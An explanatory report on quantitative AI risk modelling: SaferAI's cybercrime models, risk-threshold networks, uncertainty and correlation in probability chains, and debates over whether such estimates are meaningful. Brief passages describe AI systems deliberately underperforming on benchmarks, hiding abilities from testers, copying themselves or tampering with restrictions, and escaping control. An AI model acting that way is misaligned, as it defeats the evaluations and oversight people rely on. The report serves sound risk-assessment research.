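In December 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

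1. Choose a few scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and type of attack. The team's categories for cybercrime allowed 560 combinations, most of which it dropped as implausible, uncommon or repetitive.
2. Split the risk in each scenario into four factors. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × the attacks each one launches in a year × the probability that an attack succeeds × the damage a successful attack does.
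3. Estimate the factors for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, and pick about five of its tasks, from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if each of those tasks in turn were the hardest that the AI could solve.
6. Fit probability distributions to the answers and run the model many times with random draws from them.

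Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each launch 20 attacks a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attacks per group by 25%, the success rate by 60% and the damage per success by 10%, the total rises to $52.8 million, which is 2.6 times as high even though no single factor has doubled.

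The team drew on past incidents for the baseline and asked security experts to review the figures. It also tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests that a careful expert would notice a badly wrong baseline, though smaller errors are harder to spot.

In step 5, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The team treats the best guess as the most likely value, because that is what people tend to report, and it may be far from the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the program uses a PERT distribution, whose average is:

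(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The program calculates the two end points from the expert's range and confidence. If the end points are 10 and 120 attackers and the best guess is 20, the average is 35. Multiplying best guesses would ignore this skew.

In the resulting Bayesian network, the benchmark score is a parent of the factors that experts estimated from it. Entering an AI system's score gives a probability distribution for the yearly damage if attackers had full use of that system.

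### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. The factors depend on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 flaws from real software).

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone has ten factors with five tasks per factor, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, and then do so again after a group discussion. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

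The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised it considerably further. The factor that contributed most to the increase, out of the four, varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

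Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because the simulated experts often replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the PERT example, changing the upper end from 120 to 30 would lower the average from 35 to 20, even though the best guess is still 20. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers when the expert had meant that it made no difference.

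The human experts expected AI to increase ransomware damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The gap was mainly in quantities rather than probabilities, as it was when Lorenz and Fritz simulated the same study. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The totals for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be much too low.

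The human estimates were also very uncertain, and the uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their average for total damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high results accounted for much of the expected damage. Some individual answers look like mistakes. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

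Two simplifications probably make the estimates too high: attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and defenders do not improve their methods in response. A third probably makes them too low, because experts asked about average damage may not allow enough for rare disasters. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### A chain inside the network

An attack in these models succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the team calculates the probability of success by the chain rule. As with Carlsmith's premises, this calculation uses only one row of each step's table. The team acknowledges that the network therefore can't be used to answer other questions, such as how success at one step changes the probability of success at another. This makes the network much less able than Pilditch's to update on evidence.

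The experts condition each step only on the one before it. The team argues that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, since failure at any step makes the whole attack fail. That is true if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but the team also notes that real attacks need not follow the model's order. If a later step can succeed without an earlier one, the calculation assumes that only the step just before it matters.

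In the hidden-factor example from the beginning of this report, the true joint probability of the six premises was about 27%, and multiplying the marginals gave 1.6%. Conditioning each premise only on the one before it gives 0.5 × 0.82⁵, or 18.5%. This is much closer than the estimate that assumes full independence, but it is still almost a third too low.

The benchmark scores add some of the missing correlation. A more capable AI helps with many steps at once, and the network represents this by making the score a common cause. The network omits other common causes, such as a company's poor defences, which make every step of an attack easier. Modellers can add a common parent for such an influence, or use a copula if they can't identify the cause, but the team kept the cyber models simpler than that.

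Where attackers have several ways to complete one step, the model joins them with an OR gate and again assumes independence. If the same defence tends to block all of them, the model overestimates the chance of completing the step. This partly cancels the error from assuming independence along the chain, but nobody has estimated by how much.

Another missing link is between the probability of success and the number of attackers. The team points out that more people would probably try an attack if it worked more often. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little or great use to criminals. In the first case they launch 1,000 attacks and 5% succeed, and in the second they launch 3,000 and 15% succeed. The expected number of successes is the average of 50 and 450, or 250. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives only 200.

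### Drawing from one expert at a time

In each simulation run, the program picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. The 2023 MTAIR model instead drew each premise separately, which mixed the views of different reviewers.

Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. The first expects 16 times the baseline damage and the second expects no change, for an average of 8.5 times. If the program picked an expert afresh for each factor, each multiplier would average 1.5 and the total would average 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times. Using the same expert for all four factors in each run gives the correct average and helps keep the range from becoming too narrow.

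The technique does not help with a single expert's own uncertainty. Suppose both experts think these two views are equally likely to be right. Each should then expect 8.5 times the damage. But experts state their uncertainty about each factor separately, and the program draws each factor separately, so the result is again 5.1. Asking experts why they are uncertain, and adding that reason to the network as a common cause, would fix this. However, the experts already have 50 sets of estimates to give, and they would have to answer more questions.

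No way of sampling experts can reveal an error that they all share. This matters most for the eight scenarios in which one language model played every expert. The benchmark scores may also be too low, either because testers fail to bring out everything an AI can do or because the AI deliberately underperforms. Either would make all nine risk models underestimate the risk. The SaferAI team expects that if a network included this possibility, it would outweigh every other parameter.

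### A network for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues want to use networks for a different purpose. Many AI companies have published thresholds for cyber risk, which are levels of ability at which they would add safeguards or restrict a system. Most of these thresholds use undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and give no baseline for comparison. One of the few exceptions is the AI company Magic's threshold, which refers to cutting the cost of certain attacks at least tenfold.

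In the January 2026 proposal, the last variable in the network would be the threshold itself, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Its probabilities would change as evidence arrived about AI systems, criminals and defences. The main example is phishing, for which an illustrative diagram links the quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. Unlike the SaferAI models, it includes defence as well as attack.

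The proposal also includes a method for combining expert judgement with data. The modeller treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of imaginary cases, and uses more cases when the expert is more confident. For example, if an expert estimates that 20% of employees would open a certain kind of email, the modeller might count this as 10 openings out of 50. If 30 out of 100 employees open the email in a later trial, the combined estimate is 40 out of 150, or 27%. The expert's estimate has less influence as more real data are collected.

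Phishing data are plentiful but do not always measure the right thing. An industry group counted about four times as many attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. The increase alone does not show how much AI contributed, since much else changed over those five years. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products.

So far they have built only toy networks. They report that no standard method exists for turning AI test results into probabilities. They suggest several ways to check a future network, including testing whether it would have predicted new incidents. Even a well-tested network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a choice for society.

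### Pathways and bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for breadth instead of precise numbers. Probabilistic risk assessment is the family of methods that the Reactor Safety Study applied to nuclear power. The study's engineers could divide a reactor into parts and estimate how often each would fail, but an AI system can't be divided that way and may discover new ways to cause harm by itself.

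Their assessors therefore start from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could harm. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what could go wrong. They then trace a pathway from the system to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. They also look for ways harm could spread. For example, if many hospitals adopted AI systems with the same bias, their errors would be correlated.

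For each pathway, the assessors choose a band for likelihood and one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but the uncertainty still grows with each step. If three steps in a pathway each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

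The three approaches are at different stages:

| Approach | Main output | Treatment of dependence | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Yearly damage in dollars | Benchmark scores as common causes; one expert per draw | Nine models with numbers, one of them using human experts' estimates of AI's effect |
| Threshold network | Probability that a risk has become intolerable | Arrows between AI, attackers and defences | A proposal and toy networks |
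| Pathway assessment | Bands of likelihood and severity | Prompts to look for interactions; Bayesian networks optional | A spreadsheet tool in early user testing |

### What could carry over to loss of control

The SaferAI team believes its method would also work for loss of control, because such a scenario has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but it has tested the method in depth only on cybercrime. Modellers could still easily divide a loss-of-control scenario into steps, make test results the parents of several steps, and sample one expert at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues already include loss of control among the risks their pathways can cover.

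The baseline method would not transfer to the risk of losing control of AI, because that risk does not exist without AI and so there is no baseline figure to multiply. Experts would have to estimate each probability directly instead of judging how much AI changes a known figure. The team had a milder version of this problem with kinds of cyberattack that nobody has yet attempted, where the baseline number of attacks is zero.

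The tests are also less informative about loss of control than about misuse. A hacking benchmark measures how much an AI system can help a criminal who already intends harm. In a loss of control, the harmful goal would be the system's own, and benchmarks reveal little about what goals a system would pursue. A system with such a goal would have a reason to hide its abilities from testers, which makes the error common to test scores more serious.

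Correlation between attempts also becomes more important. Average yearly damage from cybercrime is the same whether attacks succeed independently or together, because averages add up. But for a catastrophe that can happen only once, the relevant number is the chance of at least one success, which depends on correlation. If 1,000 copies of an AI system each have an independent 0.1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If the copies share the same flaws, so that either all escape or none does, the chance is 0.1%.

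Finally, forecasts of cybercrime can be tested against observed attacks. One of the SaferAI ransomware models predicts that criminal groups will launch many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the team expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it never appeared, the team would have reason to revise the model. A model of loss of control could make testable predictions about early warning signs, but its main estimate couldn't be tested this way.

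### Demand from regulators

Governments had begun to ask for this kind of work by 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Jackson and colleagues, the California law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk.

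Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as mapping the routes from a hazard to a harm and then estimating their likelihood and severity. They accept descriptive ratings where numbers are not feasible. They suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The US aviation regulator sets such a limit, requiring that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

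In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can give such guarantees because they designed the system and know how its parts work. AI developers train their systems instead of designing them part by part, and can't yet offer the same assurance. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that could be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who sets a limit on the risk of loss of control would have to rely mainly on probabilities estimated from far less data than aviation has.

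## Uncertain inputs, untested structures and false precision

A regulator who acts on such a probability needs to know how wrong it could be. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates three sources of error in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). The same division fits models of AI risk.

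| What may be wrong | Example from AI risk | What reactor analysts do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of 40%, the superforecasters 5% | Give each number a range and recalculate |
| The structure | One gate in ASI-PATH could be AND or OR | Recalculate under other plausible assumptions |
| Completeness | Neither ASI-PATH nor the 2026 bow-tie has a separate route for gradual loss of control through economic competition | Check whether a missing item could matter, then monitor the plant and correct mistakes |

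Monitoring helps with reactors because an overlooked cause may first show up as a minor fault, but it is less reassuring when the overlooked event might be the end of human control. Pilditch's simulation and the one for the bow-tie model put ranges only on the numbers, which are the easiest of the three to handle.

### Ranges around a probability

A forecaster who gives a premise a 40% probability may think 20% or 60% would also be defensible. Forecasters can express this second-order uncertainty with a second-order distribution, which gives a weight to each value the probability might have.

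For a single event, only the average of that distribution affects the forecast. If the risk of an accident next year is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the chance of an accident next year is 10%, the same as if everyone knew the risk to be exactly 10%. The spread starts to matter when one unknown probability applies repeatedly. A known risk of 10% a year leaves a 35% chance of ten years without an accident. If the yearly risk is either 0% or 20%, and stays the same throughout, the chance is:

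0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.55

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry such ranges through a model. It repeatedly draws random values from the ranges, and Pilditch and the SaferAI team used it. SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, notes that the results can also show which inputs matter most.

A simulation can't correct the original estimate from a premise chain with independent inputs, though people often expect it to, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Suppose that each of two premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 20% or 80%. The simulation will produce 4%, 16%, 16% and 64% equally often. These average 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The simulation does show the spread of results, which has a median of 16%.

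Bayesian networks obey the same rule as long as the entries in different tables are independent, since each complete state of affairs multiplies one row from each table. That is why Pilditch's 10,000 runs ended up so close to the figure from his central values. (The rule does not cover probabilities updated on evidence, because updating involves division.)

### When high answers go together

If the inputs are correlated, the average does move:

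average of X × Y = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be above their averages together. Suppose the 20% and the 80% come from two experts, a pessimist who gives every premise 80% and an optimist who gives every premise 20%. With two premises, their totals are 64% and 4%, which average 34%, whereas multiplying the average premise probabilities gives 25%. The covariance is the nine-point difference, and the relative gap widens as the chain gets longer.

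| | Two premises | Four premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average, drawing each answer separately | 25% | 6.3% |
| Middle result, drawing each answer separately | 16% | 2.6% |
| Average, keeping each expert's answers together | 34% | 20.6% |

With negative correlation the average falls. If one expert answers 80% and 20% and the other answers 20% and 80%, both totals are 16%.

Reactor analysts face a version of this problem even when experts don't disagree. Two valves of the same design share one failure rate, so an analyst who underestimates it for one valve underestimates it for both. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance that both valves fail is 1.8 in 10,000. Squaring the average rate gives only 1 in 10,000. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and devote an appendix to it. It arises even if the valves are physically independent, because the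 analyst is uncertain about the same failure rate for both.

### Froolow's typical world

Before building the race model, Froolow used simulation to argue that the risk from AI is probably much lower than most people in the field believe. The 2022 analysis drew on a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they took the invention of AGI as given, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and excluded cases where people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity.

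Combining the answers to each question into one estimate and multiplying those estimates gave 18.7%. Froolow then had a program pick one respondent's answer at random for each question, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The average result was 9.65%, but slightly more than half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the headline estimate.

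The results are low because the probabilities are multiplied, so one optimistic (low) answer reduces the whole product and no pessimistic answer can raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even answering 100% to the next question leaves the product at 1.3%.

This correctly explains why the typical result is below the average, but it doesn't show that the average was too high. When a reader asked, Froolow multiplied the ordinary averages of the answers and got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulated average. The drop from 18.7% to about 9.7% therefore came from changing the kind of average, not from adding uncertainty. The 18.7% was based on the geometric mean of odds. To calculate this, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The 1.6% is the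 geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated results.

Froolow borrowed the sampling method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be an even chance that we were alone. The average is misleading there because it measures how many civilizations exist, when the question is whether any others exist. A probability of catastrophe is already about whether something happens, so averaging it over the possible worlds gives the overall probability.

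Critics of the analysis made this point with bets. Suppose you win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The average is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn it down. Froolow's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. Worlds with a risk above 35% had 7.6% of the weight in the simulation, so they alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability.

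Froolow did not want readers to dwell on any single figure, and most of the argument is about what to do next. A homeowner who hears that local houses have a 10% yearly chance of catching fire might buy expensive insurance. But if one bad electrician wired some of the houses, and those have a 50% chance while the rest have a 1% chance, it makes more sense for the homeowner to find out who wired their own house. Similarly, learning whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world could be very valuable.

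This assumes that the spread of survey answers corresponds to different worlds, which is doubtful. Someone may answer 50% because the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, or because alignment is equally likely to be trivial or hopeless. The survey records the same 50% for both. Any probability can also be split in many ways. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one in ten chance of 99.1% and a nine in ten chance of 0.1%. Which split is useful depends on what people can find out and what they can change, and a survey of overall probabilities doesn't show that.

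The sampling also treated each person's answers as independent. Multiplying each respondent's own answers instead gives an average of about 17.3%, nearly double the sampled figure. The geometric mean rises much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. The comparison is not exact because some respondents skipped questions. Froolow warned that the method was very sensitive to correlation, but judged the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the main conclusion. That judgment is reasonable for the claim that low results are common, but not for the average.

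Keeping each person's answers together is not automatically right either, because the survey results don't show why a respondent gives high answers throughout. If the reason is a view about how hard alignment is, the correlation belongs in the estimate. If it is only a gloomy temperament, mixing that person's answers with other people's might remove a bias.

The typical figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. Discarding the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow had also changed every answer of 0% to 1%, since a single zero in the results would have made the geometric mean zero. Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize in 2023, although Schukraft explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

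### The case against the numbers

Froolow disputed how to summarize a set of probabilities. A more radical objection is that the probabilities mean too little to be worth summarizing, and that elaborate models make the problem worse by hiding it.

The 22 experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data could justify more complicated models. Where evidence is sparse and biased, a detailed network may give a false sense of accuracy, because its result can change greatly with assumptions that nobody has good grounds for. Readers are more likely to mistake an estimate of 5% for a finding when it comes from a network of 50 variables than when it is offered as a one-line guess of "maybe 5%".

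Modelling the dependence between premises may not help either. Jackson and colleagues warn that correlations may be too uncertain to be worth adding. Three premises at 50% each have a joint probability of 12.5% if they are independent. If an expert knows they are positively correlated but can say only that the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.8, a Gaussian copula gives a joint probability between 17% and 35%. The modeller has replaced one doubtful number with a wide range, and has also had to choose a type of copula.

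In most fields, a modeller could settle doubts about a model's inputs and structure by checking its past predictions. Insurers, for example, compare flood models with flood records. AI catastrophe has no such records, and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model works without testing it against outcomes, and these models are meant to help people avoid the outcomes that would test them.

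If humanity reaches 2070 safely, we would still have little evidence about which forecasts of catastrophe were right. A forecaster who gave catastrophe a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to what happened, and one who gave it 10% will have assigned 90%. The likelihood ratio between them is only 1.1, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten.

Forecasters often base their estimates on similar past events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers several candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. It argues that none of them bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main sources of uncertainty. If that is right, the probabilities assigned to the premises in a chain are no better founded than the chain's overall probability.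 Breaking the question into premises helps only if some of them are easier to judge than the whole question.

### Models too simple to inform

Another response to missing data is to derive the risk from theory. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a theoretical model would need in order to test the claim that almost any goal pursued to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

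Their rocket example shows the method most clearly. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still is useless for judging Bob's argument, however simple and elegant it may be. A useful model must include the things the argument is about, though it can be inaccurate in other respects.

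For extinction by a powerful AI agent, Kovarik and colleagues work out that a model must at least meet these conditions:

- Things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, are not basic elements of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would tell us nothing about the difficulty of specifying goals.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
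- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has some way around restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with a restriction that is part of the environment, or exploit something its designers did not know about.

The modeller must also try to represent reality. To prove anything rigorously, experts would have to find the AI's best strategy, as they can in some versions of poker, but each of the conditions makes that harder. The real world satisfies all of them and is far too complicated to solve, while the problems that researchers can solve tend to leave out what the argument depends on. Experiments are not an easy substitute, because they may require building the powerful AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger could be real even if current scientific methods cannot detect it.

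The conclusion is narrow because its conditions come from one argument about AI that optimizes without limit, and such AI may never exist. The claim that a model meeting all the conditions would be too complex to analyse is plausible but unproven. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might learn something by splitting the question into smaller problems and building a manageable model of each. Premise chains and networks try to split the question this way, but they avoid the mathematical difficulty by asking experts how a powerful AI would behave, and the experts have no solved model to consult either.

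### What the defenders reply

People who reject detailed models still have to make decisions about AI, and those decisions depend on some view of the risk. Someone who says "about 5%" without a model has made implicit assumptions about how hard alignment is, how well people would respond to accidents and how these are related. Leaving out a correlation amounts to assuming that it is zero. In the three-premise example, the 12.5% figure depends on that assumption, although the expert is sure that the correlation is positive. The range from 17% to 35% is less precise but closer to what the expert believes.

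This is a good reply to people who prefer a single overall guess. It is weaker against people who would give no number and base policy on other grounds, such as whether a precaution would be worthwhile across a wide range of risks. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model can be useful even before it is quantified, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. They also propose listing each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, so that its maintainers can see what to revise when a much more capable AI system appears.

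The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find which ones deserve attention. In Carlsmith's chain, raising premise 6 from 95% to certainty moves the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while raising premise 5 from 10% to 80% moves the total from 1.3% to 10.3%. Doubling any premise would double the total, so the premises differ only in how far someone could reasonably move them. Froolow's survey points to the same part of the argument as premise 5. The question of whether people could contain a misaligned AI best separated high-risk from low-risk results, and it accounted for nearly all the difference between self-described experts and other respondents.

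Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are multiplied together, because the effect of a change depends on what else has changed. Shapley values address this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order of changes. Suppose two forecasters disagree about premises P and Q. One puts them at 40% and 20%, for a product of 8%, and the other at 80% and 60%, for 48%.

| Order of changes | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
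|---|---|---|
| P first | +8 points | +32 points |
| Q first | +24 points | +16 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | +16 points | +24 points |

The two averages add up to the whole 40-point disagreement, and Q accounts for more of it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether such a ranking of inputs holds when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but it can still be wrong. This kind of analysis can't detect a variable missing from the model.

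Researchers can also test parts of a model when they can't test the whole. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI system's help, and a modeller can compare the improvement with experts' predictions. Such partial tests work best for misuse. For loss of control, researchers may have experiments on whether monitors catch misbehaving systems, but they have none on whether humanity would recover from losing power to AI.

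A decision may not require an accurate estimate of total risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same precautions in the same order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model estimates the risk at 2% and another at 20%. In both, better monitoring removes a third of the risk, outside audits a fifth and staff training a twentieth. If the three cost the same, a funder can choose monitoring without deciding which model is right.

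But many important choices depend on the total risk. A costly pause in AI development might be justified if the risk is 20% but not if it is 2%, and a legal limit on risk is meaningless without an estimate to compare with it. Jackson and colleagues accept this, and add that models covering only some scenarios may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can help in choosing between precautions, but a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper bound. The ranking of precautions can also change with the structure of the model, as it did for Bostrom and Goertzel on whether to confine an AI.

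### Averaging over models

If nobody knows which structure is right, one option is to use several and average the results, with a weight for each:

P(catastrophe) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + wₙ × Pₙ

Here P₁ is the probability according to the first model, w₁ is the probability that this model is the right one to use, and the weights add up to 1. Participants in the workshop on the MTAIR project's 2023 model wanted something similar. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, they thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism because it makes survival easy, but they preferred to balance it with a structure biased towards pessimism rather than replace it with one.

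The result then depends heavily on the weights. Carlsmith's premises give 5.1%, and Soares's illustrative list of things that must go right gives 77.5%. The average is 41% with equal weights and 23% if Carlsmith's structure has three times the weight. In both cases, most of the total comes from the more alarming model, so the main task is to decide how much credence that model deserves.

Bayesian model averaging uses evidence to set the weights. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what actually happened, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Weather forecasters can keep updating the weights because they learn every day how well each model predicted. Jackson and colleagues cite work showing that the method produces well-calibrated weather forecasts with narrower ranges than the raw collection of models.

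Models of AI risk could gain or lose weight in this way only through events that precede a catastrophe. Suppose that two models start with equal weights and put the risk at 30% and 2%, for an average of 16%. The first gave a 60% chance of some warning sign appearing by 2030, and the second gave a 20% chance. If the sign appears, the weights become 75% and 25%, and the average rises to 23%. This requires models that make predictions about the next few years. Most chains and trees of AI catastrophe make none, so their weights stay where people first set them.

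Jackson and colleagues regard agreement between models built on different assumptions as grounds for more confidence, and disagreement as a clue to which assumptions matter. This is sound if the assumptions are different. In 2022, Froolow searched two forums for quantified models of AI risk and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews that put new numbers into his structure. Averaging all eleven would provide some evidence of how people estimate his six premises, but almost none about whether those are the right premises.

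If every model leaves out the same route to catastrophe, averaging them cannot make up for the omission, whatever the weights, and their agreement may make it harder to notice. A modeller could add an allowance for missing routes. Suppose the models agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the missing routes are independent of the others. If the missing routes have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 6%, and if they have a 20% chance, it is 24%. The allowance would then affect the total more than anything in the models, and the experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that people would set it too low.
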